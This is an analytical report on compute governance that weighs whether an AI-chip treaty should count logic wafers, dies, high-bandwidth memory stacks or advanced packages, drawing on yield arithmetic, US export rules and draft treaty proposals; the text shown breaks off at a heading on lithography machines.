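# Which manufacturing step to count for AI chips: wafers, dies, advanced packaging or high-bandwidth memory

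## How an AI chip is made and where its output can be counted

An AI chip is a processor specialised for the parallel arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design most of the leading ones. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates nearly all of them, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, and the computing capacity they add each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024.

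An international agreement to limit or track AI chip production would need a quantity that inspectors could count at a factory. The four candidates are silicon wafers, the logic dies cut from them, the stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that supply those dies with data, and the finished packages that hold dies and memory together. People in the industry use "chip" for both a bare piece of silicon and the complete packaged device, so the same Nvidia product can count as two chips or one. Sales figures for AI chips refer to the complete device.

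### From blank wafer to finished package

Nvidia's B300, also known as Blackwell Ultra, is a good chip to follow because it made up 63% of the company's AI chip sales by the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI's methodology for estimating how many components AI chips consume. Nvidia describes the B300 as two very large logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculations) and eight stacks of memory that work as a single processor.

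Production starts when a blank wafer, a 300 mm disc of silicon, enters a chip factory, or fab. TSMC makes the B300's dies on a process it calls 4NP, which belongs to its 5 nm generation. The industry calls these generations process nodes and the newest ones "leading-edge". The fab lays down a film, coats it with a light-sensitive chemical, projects a pattern onto it with ultraviolet light and etches away part of the film, then repeats the cycle, for hundreds of steps in all. The machines work on the whole wafer at once, so every die on it is finished at the same time, months after the start (Grunewald and Phenicie, *How AI Chips Are Made*). An inspector at the fab could count wafers going in or coming out. The two totals will differ whenever the fab is speeding up, slowing down or scrapping wafers.

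One B300 uses only a small part of a wafer. Epoch AI puts the largest logic die that current equipment can print at about 850 mm², and both of the B300's dies are close to that size. Together they cover roughly one fortieth of a wafer's area of about 70,700 mm². But rectangular dies leave unused space around the edge of a round wafer, so only about 60 whole dies fit, enough for 30 chips. After defective dies are discarded, each chip accounts for between a twenty-fifth and a fifteenth of a wafer.

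Testing the wafer and cutting it up takes another one to four weeks. The output is individual logic dies, sorted into good and bad, and each B300 needs two good ones.

The memory comes from different factories, where a memory maker stacks thin memory dies and connects them with vertical wires that run through the silicon. The B300 has eight of these stacks, each with twelve dies and 36 GB, for a total of 96 memory dies and 288 GB. Outsiders can check this on the finished product. For TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300*, analysts removed a stack from a B300, X-rayed and sectioned it, and identified it as a twelve-high stack made by Micron.

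The packaging plant combines the dies and memory stacks. The wiring between them has to be far denser than a circuit board allows, so the plant sets them side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of very fine wiring. This is called advanced packaging, and most frontier AI chips use TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Like the fab, the plant works on 300 mm wafers, each holding several packages, so analysts quote CoWoS capacity in wafers per month. These packaging wafers are separate from the fab's logic wafers, and adding the two counts together would be meaningless. After final tests, some at extreme temperatures and voltages, the package is ready to ship.

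| Unit | Amount in one B300 | Approximate time before shipment |
|---|---|---|
| Completed logic wafer | 1/15 to 1/25 of a wafer, allowing for defects | 10 weeks |
| Good logic die | 2 | 8 weeks or slightly more |
| HBM stack | 8 | 8 weeks on entering the package, longer at the memory factory |
| Package | 1 | 8 weeks on entering the packaging line, close to zero on leaving it |

These times are Epoch AI's assumptions, and they are uncertain. Its plausible range is 8 to 14 weeks for the wafer and 6 to 10 for packaging, and its FAQ on the same data puts the wafer at 12 weeks. The delays are long enough to affect comparisons between counts from two places. With a ten-week lag, about 75% of the logic wafers behind one quarter's shipments belong to the previous quarter. At the end of September 2025, for example, some Blackwell chips had already used logic wafers but had not yet received any packaging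 or memory. An inspector who compared that quarter's wafers with that quarter's packages would have found that some silicon seemed to be missing, even if nobody had hidden any.

Finished chips can also sit unsold in a warehouse. Nvidia wrote down its stock of the H20, a chip for the Chinese market, after the US restricted exports in April 2025. Epoch AI infers from the size of the loss that the write-down covered 600,000 to 700,000 chips. Reuters reported about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of that year. A count at any of the four factory points would have included all of these chips, which would not appear in sales records.

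### Why output shrinks along the way

Yield is the share of wafers, dies or packages that work. A speck of dust or a slight misalignment can ruin a die, and a larger die is more likely to have such a flaw. If defects fall evenly across the wafer, yield drops exponentially as die area grows. Epoch AI puts the typical yield of logic dies at advanced nodes between 50% and 85%. Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, went from two dies of about 665 mm² in its 2025 flagship to two of about 400 mm² in the next one, and Epoch AI thinks yield was probably the reason.

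Packaging has higher yields, with the older version of CoWoS succeeding 95% to 99% of the time and the newer one that Blackwell chips need doing somewhat worse. But a failure at this stage is expensive, because the plant throws away the good dies and memory already attached. For the B200, the B300's predecessor, Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* attributes $2,900 of the cost to HBM, $1,100 to packaging and less than 15% to the logic dies.

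Suppose, in round numbers, that 90% of packages and 70% of logic dies work. To ship 100 B300s, TSMC has to start about 111 packages, which takes 222 good dies and 889 HBM stacks. Only 200 of the dies and 800 of the stacks leave the plant in working chips. To get 222 good dies, the fab must print about 317, or a little over five wafers' worth. The same 100 chips would need more than seven wafers if die yield were 50%, and fewer than four and a half if it were 85%.

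An inspector who counts at an earlier step needs to know more about yield to work out how many chips the count implies, and neither TSMC nor the designers publish their yields. To reconcile the count, somebody also has to test every die that the factory writes off as defective, or watch it being destroyed.

### From objects to computing power

None of these counts is yet a measure of computing power. US export law supplies one in the form of total processing performance (TPP). The definition, as it stands in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), is:

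TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations (multiply two numbers, add the result to a third), in trillions per second. The formula multiplies by 2 because datasheets count the multiplication and the addition separately, so a speed taken from a datasheet normally includes this factor already. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. A chip's TPP is the total for all its processing units, at whichever supported bit length gives the highest result.

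For example, Nvidia lists the 16-bit speed of its H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, as 1,979 trillion operations per second. That figure assumes "sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data. Without sparsity, the speed is half as high, according to a footnote in Nvidia (2024). The US definition allows only the figure without sparsity, about 989 trillion, and multiplying that by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. At 8 bits the chip is twice as fast but each number is half as long, so the TPP is the same.

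Many analysts prefer to state computing power as a number of H100s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak 8-bit speed, again without sparsity, by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips sold. Google's TPU v7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

TPP and the 8-bit measure usually agree, because halving the bit length usually doubles the speed. The B300 is an exception. At 8 bits it does 5,000 trillion operations per second, which makes it about 2.5 H100-equivalents. At 4 bits its speed triples to 15,000 trillion, which gives it a TPP of 60,000, or 3.8 times the H100's. Epoch AI uses 8-bit speed in its sales data and TPP in its study of Huawei. If an agreement set a limit in H100-equivalents without naming the number format, the parties could differ by 50% on how much Nvidia's best-selling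 chip counts toward it.

A deeper weakness of both measures is that they are calculated from a chip's specifications and leave out memory, the links between chips, and software. The H200 has 141 GB of memory against the H100's 80 GB and handles many real tasks faster, yet the two have identical processing performance, as IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* points out. The gap between computing power and real-world performance seems to be widening. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6-fold. When the US Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) eased its policy on selling chips like the H200 to China, it set a ceiling on memory bandwidth as well as TPP. Still, anyone can calculate TPP from a datasheet before a chip has run a program, which isn't possible with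 any measure of real-world performance.

### Four tests for a counting point

When fewer firms perform a step, there are fewer sites to inspect and fewer governments that must consent. TSMC has an estimated 85% to 95% of the world's capacity for making logic chips at 5 nm and below, and it does most of the advanced packaging. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory.

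How hard a step is to hide depends on both the factory and what it produces. A leading-edge fab is hard to hide because it is a very large building full of specialised machines. An HBM stack is only about 11 mm on a side, and smugglers do move them. Epoch AI's central estimate is that Huawei will build about 80,000 chips in 2026 with smuggled stacks, in addition to chips that use stacks from an older stockpile.

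The item counted should be hard to do without, because a producer that can reach similar computing power another way will do so once counting starts. Half of Huawei's expected 2026 output, 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips, probably uses slower, more ordinary memory instead of HBM. As a result, the chip has half the memory bandwidth of Huawei's previous flagship, and Huawei aims it at the part of running a model where bandwidth matters least. A count of HBM stacks would miss these chips.

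How closely the count tracks the computing power that frontier AI uses depends on how much of the step's output goes into AI chips and how much computing power each unit represents. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four big US designers took about 90% of the world's HBM and 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, but only around 10% of its advanced logic wafers. AI's true share is a little higher in each case because other designers also make AI chips. Nvidia will make about four times as many AI chips as Huawei in 2026 (5.9 million against 1.5 million), but those chips will provide roughly 25 times as much computing power.

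There is no reason to expect a step that does well on one of these tests to do well on the others. The number of firms depends on cost and know-how, while AI's share of the output depends on who else wants the product. Logic wafers come almost entirely from one company, but most of them go into phones, PCs and networking equipment, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) notes. HBM goes almost entirely into AI, but producers have already found a partial way around it. A step can also have few firms today for reasons that would no longer hold under a treaty. Grunewald and Phenicie judge packaging to be less complex than fabrication, so TSMC may dominate it partly because customers like to have both done in one place.

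The more narrowly an agreement defines what it counts, the less irrelevant output it includes, but the easier it becomes to build something just outside the definition. Counting every leading-edge wafer leaves a chipmaker almost no way to avoid the count, but it requires monitoring the whole phone industry. The results also change over time. The four designers' share of HBM rose from about 66% in 2024 to 90% in 2025, and their share of logic wafers should rise as Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, moves to 3 nm.

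## What treaty drafts and export rules already count

Most proposals for an international AI agreement include some tracking of chip production, but they tend to leave open what inspectors would count. US export rules are more exact because companies have to apply them to real orders, and some customers try to get around them. But the rules serve a different purpose, which is to determine which products need a licence.

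### What the count is for

A production cap limits how much the industry may make in a year. It can still work with a moderate counting error, as long as the error doesn't favour one country. New capacity doubles about every nine months, so a 10% error in the total equals a little over five weeks of growth. But the cap must convert the objects it counts into computing power. If it limited only the number of chips, a manufacturer could replace H100s with B300s and get at least 2.5 times as much computing power from the same allowance.

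A register of every new chip needs a much more complete count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would confine any set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents to a monitored facility. Seven B300s exceed that limit if measured by 8-bit speed, and five exceed it if measured by TPP. If the register missed 1% of Nvidia's expected output for 2026, 59,000 chips would go unrecorded, enough for thousands of clusters above the limit.

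Lost chips are also hard to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that outsiders can still spot most data centres of about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding them, but that smaller ones are much harder to detect. The paper also reports that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to an owning company. Much of the rest could probably be traced with more work, but Koopmanschap and Barten still expect about a million chips to be unaccounted for.

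A register needs an identity for each object more than it needs yield estimates or precise measures of speed. It is easy to assign an identity to a finished package, but harder to carry one over from a wafer that will become 25 chips, with some of its dies discarded.

To verify that production has stopped, inspectors only have to determine whether output is zero, so they don't need yields or a conversion into computing power. But they must cover every site and decide at which step output should be zero. If a fab stops making AI dies, its finished wafers can supply the packaging line for about ten more weeks, and stored dies can supply it for longer. Stopping the packaging line ends the supply of new chips sooner, but dies and memory can accumulate for a restart. A leading-edge fab that keeps making phone chips will still have output after it stops making AI dies.

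### What the drafts choose

Article VI of the draft by Scher and colleagues covers production in the most detail. Monitoring would cover both HBM and logic chips from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly. In their commentary, they suggest starting with HBM production, logic dies and the steps that follow, along with key inputs such as extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. These machines print the finest patterns on a wafer, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them.

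Their main reason is that logic fabrication and HBM production are both concentrated, and they add that probably only two or three plants run the 5 nm process used for most AI chips. They also expect little disruption to the rest of the chip industry, because they consider AI chips easy to tell apart from phone chips by their large HBM capacity and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices.

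This second argument works better at the end of the production line than at the beginning. HBM is joined to the logic die only in the packaging plant, so an inspector at the fab can't use it to pick out the AI wafers. The matrix circuits are already on the wafer, but seeing them takes a microscope or access to the design. Scher and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the same commentary that a chip's function is difficult to judge from the outside, and they leave the definition of an AI chip to an annex that has yet to be written. One of their precedents is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors weigh, and in some cases X-ray, any vehicle leaving a former missile factory that was big enough to carry a missile. Vehicle size wouldn't narrow a search for HBM in the same way, because a stack is small enough to fit in a coat pocket.

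The draft uses its count mainly for a register that would track each new chip until it is installed in a declared facility. The treaty's Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, could also limit annual production to what is needed to replace ageing chips and expand modestly. The limit is meant to prevent a country from stockpiling chips and then leaving the treaty. The article gives no unit for it.

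Production would have to halt at any facility that inspectors can't track. If monitoring production and preventing smuggling proved infeasible altogether, Scher and colleagues propose banning all new AI chips. They prefer monitoring because a ban would give up the value of chips for permitted uses. Even under a ban, inspectors would have to confirm that each fab was making only non-AI chips or had shut down, so they would still need a way to recognise an AI wafer.

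Article V of the draft counts a broken or surplus AI chip as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction. This rule is worth extending to rejected dies because it would stop a fab from writing off good ones as defective, though it would require a lot of supervised destruction.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) centers on a cap on chip production. Chip-producing countries would agree on quotas for high-performance AI chips and license manufacturers to fill them, much as the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets annual production quotas for controlled drugs. Chipmakers would record every batch of wafers in a tamper-proof digital ledger, and inspectors would check compliance by comparing the ledger with factory output and shipping data.

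So the quota is in chips while the ledger is in wafers, and the proposal has no rule for converting between them. Depending on yield, a quota of one million B300s could require 40,000 to 67,000 wafers. A fab that declared the low yield but achieved the high one could make nearly 1.7 million chips from the wafers it had declared for one million. Al Ramiah and colleagues also suggest defining a high-performance chip partly by its score on MLPerf, a set of standard AI benchmarks that can't be run on an unfinished wafer.

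Other proposals start at the fab to track where chips go, not to enforce a cap. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposes counting AI chips on the production lines of high-end fabs. He found fewer than two dozen such fabs worldwide at 14 nm or below. The wafers, and later the dies, would move under a chain of custody, with the last recorded holder responsible for any that went missing. Each finished chip's ID would then go into a directory of owners.

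Shavit wanted custody to continue past the fab because the facilities that cut and package wafers were less concentrated than the fabs. This has changed for frontier AI chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten now list TSMC's dominance of advanced packaging among the reasons tracking is feasible. Custody tracking still makes sense, but the case for making the fab the main counting point is weaker than it was in 2023. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose tracking chips from fabrication onward "if this remains a tight bottleneck", using a registry of production sites, custody records and fab inspections that include inventory audits. They think countries could have such inspections running in less than a year.

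In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) describes a stricter arrangement as a hypothetical, not a policy suggestion. Fabs would keep accounts of their chip-making machines as well as their AI chips, inspectors would monitor everything entering or leaving, and instruments would be installed in the production line. One advantage of counting machines is that there are far fewer of them than chips.

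*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that inspectors could use a fab's floor area or its number of lithography machines to put an upper bound on its output. Both are hard to fake once an inspector is in the building. But the bound covers everything the fab could make. At TSMC, where most advanced wafers go into products other than AI chips, it would be roughly ten times actual AI production. The bound could expose a declaration of more output than the fab could produce, or support a halt if the machines were sealed, but it would be of little use for enforcing a production cap.

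Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, including most of those above, and marked which measures each one contains.

| Measure | Proposals that include it, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Registry of chip locations | 7 |
| Tracking of chip production | 6 |
| Inspection of chip fabs | 3 |
| Cap on chip production | 2 |

The two proposals with caps are the one by Al Ramiah and colleagues and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. No category in the comparison specifies a wafer, die, memory stack or package as the legal quantity. A mark means only that a proposal has at least one policy of that type, so the six proposals marked for production tracking may each track something different.

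The numbers in the proposals concern the use of computing power. Four of the eight proposals cap the operations used to train a single model, at levels from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. Koopmanschap and Barten list no equivalent figure for production. They judge that tracking, transfer controls and the power to halt untracked fabs would be technically sufficient to keep new chips under control, and they regard covert fabs for frontier chips as infeasible for now. They base this judgement on how concentrated the supply chain is. Their analysis assumes that the tracking works and does not cover how the US and China would check each other's tracking.

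### Definitions from US export law

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, added HBM to the list of products that need a licence. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the entry is 3A090.c and took effect on 2 December, with some compliance dates delayed to the end of the month. It covers HBM with a memory bandwidth density above 2, calculated as bandwidth in gigabytes per second divided by the area of the stack or package in square millimetres. A stack like those in the B300 delivers about 1,000 GB/s from roughly 120 mm², a density of around 8.

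This definition works well for an inspector, who needs only a datasheet and a ruler to apply it, and a manufacturer can't escape it by renaming the product. It is rougher as a unit for counting, because a stack at 3 and a stack at 10 both qualify and would each count as one. Huawei's Ascend 950PR may contain nothing that meets the definition. The control also came after Chinese buyers had built up stocks, which a licence requirement for new exports doesn't cover.

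In its 2023 rules for logic chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security told chip manufacturers to treat more than 50 billion transistors plus HBM as a sign that a product was probably a restricted AI chip, whatever the customer said about its performance. By January 2025 the bureau had concluded that this wasn't enough. Some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could exceed the performance limit. A customer could also order a die just under the threshold from one company and have another package it into a product well above it.

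Fabs cannot reliably check a chip's performance directly, because contracts can prohibit them from analysing a customer's design files, and even with the files it is hard to work out how fast a chip will be. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore turned to properties that manufacturers can verify. A fab knows which process node it is using, but establishing the transistor count of the finished product requires communication between the fab and the packaging company.

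The resulting foundry rule covers all logic chips made at 16/14 nm and below, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*. The US presumes that such a chip is a restricted AI chip unless a designer that the bureau has approved or authorised vouches for it, or the packager attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The packager must be either the fab itself, working outside China and other listed countries, or an approved packaging company. The law firm ArentFox Schiff reports higher limits for packages without HBM, of 35 billion transistors for exports completed in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

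The rule approximates a package's transistor count by multiplying the area of each die by the transistor density of its process node and adding up the results. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors on about 814 mm² of silicon, and at that density 30 billion transistors take up around 300 mm². So in practice, the rule limits the area of advanced silicon in one package.

Of the texts discussed here, the foundry rule bears most directly on which step to count. The bureau wrote it after observing persistent attempts at evasion, and its test starts at the fab but can't be completed until packaging. If a treaty defined AI chips by their dies alone, a manufacturer could get around the definition by splitting the same silicon into smaller dies and joining them later.

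The rule still doesn't limit quantity, as a cap must. It applies to each package separately, so a package with 29 billion transistors passes whether the customer orders ten or ten million. The closest US example of a quantity limit is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), now defunct. One of its exceptions let exporters send a single recipient any mix of eligible chips with a combined TPP of up to 26.9 million a year, equivalent to about 1,700 H100s or 450 B300s. A production cap in computing power would also have to allow any mix within a total, although the Diffusion Rule applied its limit to finished chips at export, not to production inside a factory.

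These definitions have also needed frequent revision. The Bureau of Industry and Security corrected the foundry rule within a month of publishing it. The rule also included a scheduled change. After 13 April 2026, according to the law firm WSGR, a designer had to apply for approval to count as authorised, and that status would last only 180 days. A single government can revise its rules whenever it wants, but a treaty would need an agreed procedure for revisions, or its definition of an AI chip would be out of date within a product generation or two.

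### Two older treaties

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, and the international safeguards on nuclear material offer precedents for how to count and where to start. The Protocol caps the production of listed chemicals in weighted tonnes. Each country multiplies its tonnage of a chemical by that chemical's power to destroy ozone relative to CFC-11, then adds up the results within each group of chemicals, so a tonne of CFC-115 counts as 0.6 tonnes. Countries may subtract whatever they destroy with approved technology or use up entirely in making other chemicals. For AI chips, TPP could serve as the weight, and bad dies scrapped under supervision could be subtracted. Under the standard nuclear safeguards agreement for states without nuclear weapons, the full procedures start once uranium is pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment, so they don't apply to mining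 or ore processing. Before that point, states mainly report exports and imports. A silicon wafer reaches the comparable stage inside the fab, when machines print an AI chip's pattern on it, because from then on it can't become a phone chip.

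## Counting wafers at chip fabs

A wafer count is hard to avoid, but only about a tenth of leading-edge wafers become AI chips, so inspectors could count every wafer correctly and still not know how many AI chips would be made.

### How inspectors would take the count

Each country would first declare its fabs and each fab's process nodes, monthly capacity and lithography machines. Buildings that can pass wafers to each other must count as one site. Otherwise, a wafer could start in a declared building and receive its AI circuits in an undeclared one.

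At each site, wafer starts should balance against completed wafers:

wafers started = wafers completed + wafers scrapped + increase in wafers still in production

The last term can be large. A fab that starts 100,000 wafers a month and takes three months to finish each one has about 300,000 in production at any time. If it raises its starts by 10%, its output doesn't rise to match for three months, and in that time it starts 30,000 more wafers than it finishes.

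Completed wafers are a better basis for a production cap than wafer starts, because a scrapped wafer never becomes a chip. Starts give a few months' warning of an increase, and inspectors can compare them with the fab's purchases of blank wafers. Inspectors need both counts to see whether any wafers went missing during production. They also have to account for the test wafers that fabs run to check their machines.

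Counting wafers is fairly easy. A modern fab marks each wafer with a serial number, moves wafers in sealed boxes of up to 25 and logs every step in software. The fab controls that software, so inspectors would want to compare the log with footage from their own cameras where blank wafers enter and finished ones leave.

Establishing what each wafer is for is harder, because the record would have to give its process node and customer, and customer lists are trade secrets. For military chips, they may also be state secrets. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call this the transparency-security tradeoff, in which the openness that would prove compliance may also make a state less secure.

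*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates fab inspections at medium readiness, meaning they would take significant effort to put into practice. It suggests that inspectors might enforce, for example, a maximum number of chips and a list of authorised designs. Inspectors could enforce the list through photomasks, the plates that carry a chip's pattern. Each design needs its own set, so inspectors could register every set under a code number and log how many wafers the fab exposes with it. This would link each wafer to a design while revealing less than a customer list does.

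### What outsiders can estimate today

Analysts have no access to the fabs, so they estimate wafer counts from TSMC's accounts. TSMC publishes each node's share of its wafer revenue every quarter. Epoch AI converts that share to dollars and divides it by an estimated price per wafer. In the third quarter of 2025, TSMC (2025) reported that 3 nm accounted for 23% of wafer revenue, which Epoch AI estimates at $6.64 billion. At $20,000 a wafer, that is 332,000 wafers. Epoch AI then assumes that TSMC has 90% of the world's capacity at these nodes, which gives a world total of 369,000 wafers.

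The same calculation for all of 2025 gives about 3.83 million completed wafers, with 1.42 million at 3 nm and 2.41 million at 5 nm. TSMC made about 3.45 million of them.

SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, has its own estimates of TSMC's 3 nm shipments, and Epoch AI uses them as a cross-check.

| 2025 | TSMC's 3 nm revenue | Wafers, Epoch AI | Wafers, SemiAnalysis | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
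| Q1 | $4.87 billion | 244,000 | 215,000 | 13% |
| Q2 | $6.03 billion | 302,000 | 285,000 | 6% |
| Q3 | $6.64 billion | 332,000 | 300,000 | 11% |
| Q4 | $8.01 billion | 400,000 | 385,000 | 4% |
| Year | $25.55 billion | 1,278,000 | 1,185,000 | 8% |

An 8% gap is small for a market study, but it amounts to 93,000 wafers. The comparison also leaves out the 5 nm generation, which makes up more than 60% of the total and includes Nvidia's current chips. One likely cause of the gap is that Epoch AI uses a fixed price all year, while real prices vary by customer, contract and version of the process.

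Epoch AI's ranges are wider. It considers prices from $17,000 to $22,000 for a 3 nm wafer and from $16,000 to $19,000 for a 5 nm wafer, with TSMC's share between 85% and 95%. If every assumption were wrong in the same direction, the world total for 2025 could be as low as 3.3 million wafers or as high as 4.6 million. Such an error is unlikely, but nobody could use this method to enforce a cap.

The annual count also depends on timing. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI gives a supply of only 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers for the chips shipped in 2025. It assumed that fabs made the logic dies about 16 weeks before shipment, so a third of the production period fell in 2024, when output was lower. An annual cap would have to specify which date determines the year a wafer counts toward.

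The method is also going out of date as prices change. *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%* (黃, 2026) reports that TSMC's revenue reached $46.72 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with 33% of wafer revenue from 3 nm. If wafers brought in the same share of total revenue as a year earlier, about 87%, then 3 nm earned roughly $13.4 billion. At $20,000 each, that would be more than 220,000 wafers a month. But TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026) cites supply-chain sources who expected TSMC to reach only 180,000 a month by the end of the year. Either a price closer to $25,000 or an error in the capacity figure could explain the gap, and an inspector in the fab could settle the question in a day.

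### Who can make these wafers

TSMC is also close to making 100,000 wafers a month at 2 nm, according to TechNode. Epoch AI's figures put its 5 nm output at an average of about 180,000 wafers a month in 2025, but the company is converting some of those lines to 3 nm. It is also adding 3 nm plants in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan, so counting wafers even at TSMC alone requires the consent of several governments.

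Samsung and Intel also make leading-edge wafers, but estimates of their output are much less precise. Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) puts Samsung's share of contract chipmaking revenue at 5.9% in the second quarter of 2026, just ahead of 5.4% for SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. These figures cover both old and new processes, and Intel mostly makes its own processors, so its contract revenue would be a poor guide to its output. Epoch AI's assumption that TSMC makes 90% of leading-edge wafers leaves about 380,000 for all other producers combined in 2025. That remainder would be about 610,000 if TSMC's share were 85%, and about 180,000 if it were 95%.

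China's capacity is even less certain. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* compares estimates from early 2026. The newspaper Nikkei reported current output of under 20,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and 5 nm, while SemiAnalysis modelled roughly 50,000 for SMIC's advanced nodes in 2025. The bank UBS estimated 30,000 to 50,000, but included everything at 28 nm and below. The gap between the Nikkei and SemiAnalysis figures is about 30,000 wafers a month, or 360,000 a year, though some of it may come from comparing output with capacity.

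All the forecasts show capacity growing. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) forecasts that SMIC will have capacity for 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and calls these figures conservative. Nikkei's sources gave figures for all of China of 100,000 a month within one to two years and another 500,000 by 2030. But SMIC's co-chief executive has said that some of the machines it bought can't go into use in 2026 because it lacks the accompanying equipment. Demand is unlikely to be the constraint, since 15 Chinese AI chipmakers are competing for SMIC's 7 nm-class lines (Liang and Li, 2026, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*).

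New producers are also appearing. Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, is starting 7 nm production and may reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* (2026). Two companies linked to Huawei, PengXinWei and Dongguan Guangmao, are building pilot lines and development capacity, including for processes more advanced than 10 nm, according to Tom's Hardware. Patel and Kourabi's team thought in 2025 that Huawei's own fabs might outproduce SMIC within a year. That forecast now looks too early, because Tom's Hardware still described SMIC as China's only 7 nm producer in early 2026.

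A fab can produce more than its declared capacity. Hua Hong reported running at 102.8% of capacity in August 2026 and SMIC at 93.7%, according to TrendForce's *China's Top Two Foundries Hit Capacity Crunch* (2026). A treaty that allowed each fab its declared capacity would miss Hua Hong's extra 2.8%.

### How many AI chips a 1% error could hide

If inspectors missed 1% of the 3.83 million leading-edge wafers made in 2025, they would miss about 38,000. A wafer holds about 62 dies of the largest size. If 70% of the dies work and each package uses two, a wafer supplies nearly 22 AI chips. The missed wafers would therefore be enough for roughly 800,000 chips, compared with the 4.5 million or so that Nvidia sold that year. The total would be about 590,000 if 50% of the dies worked and about 1 million if 85% did. Packaging losses would reduce these totals by between a few per cent and 10%.

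This is the worst case, because it assumes that every missing wafer carries AI dies. If the count missed wafers at random, only about one in ten of them would carry AI dies, and the number of uncounted AI chips would be closer to 80,000. But a government that wanted to cheat would hide AI wafers, so treaty negotiators have to plan for something near the larger number.

To keep the possible error below 1% of Nvidia's sales, inspectors could lose track of no more than about 2,100 wafers a year, or one in 1,800. A fab's internal records should be precise enough for that. Revenue-based estimates are too imprecise because they differ by tens of thousands of wafers for a single node.

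### Could a fab stay secret?

A government could hide AI wafers by building a fab that it never declares. Production volume alone would not reveal it. Making 100,000 chips like the B300 in a year takes about 4,600 wafers, or fewer than 400 a month, while TSMC will soon be able to process 180,000 a month on its 3 nm lines alone. One good wafer supplies more than 50 H100-equivalents, over three times the amount that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow outside a monitored facility.

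Even a small fab needs nearly the whole set of machines, a very clean and stable building, a reliable supply of power, ultrapure water and special gases, and engineers who have run such a process before. Few people have that experience, and rivals would notice if many of them changed jobs at once. Barnett and colleagues cite the cost, size and fragility of chip production as reasons a moratorium would be feasible. They give high readiness ratings to watching for new fabs and to using satellite images and electricity monitoring to verify that a fab has shut down. The same methods can't show what a working fab is making.

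Koopmanschap and Barten expect covert fabs to remain incapable of making frontier AI chips in the coming years. But they say that if dangerous projects come to need less computing power, smaller and simpler fabs would become useful, and building one in secret could eventually become feasible. They argue that hidden data centres would become the more pressing problem first, because a useful fab would still be larger and easier to find than a data centre big enough for the same project.

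China's expansion is the best available test of these claims, and the results are mixed. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) estimates that Huawei's network of fabs spent $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024. Outside analysts noticed spending on that scale and can name several of the companies involved. This supports the view that a large fab programme can't stay secret. But analysts disagree by a factor of more than two about how many advanced wafers China makes. Export controls also gave these companies a strong reason to hide what they were doing, much as a treaty would.

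So the claim seems right for a secret fab that makes chips to Nvidia's standard, but it is weaker for 7 nm-class chips. It also doesn't cover a case that may be more likely, in which a known fab declared for older chips has a few advanced lines. Satellite images wouldn't reveal those lines, so inspectors would also need the right to visit fabs declared for older chips.

### Lithography machines as a check

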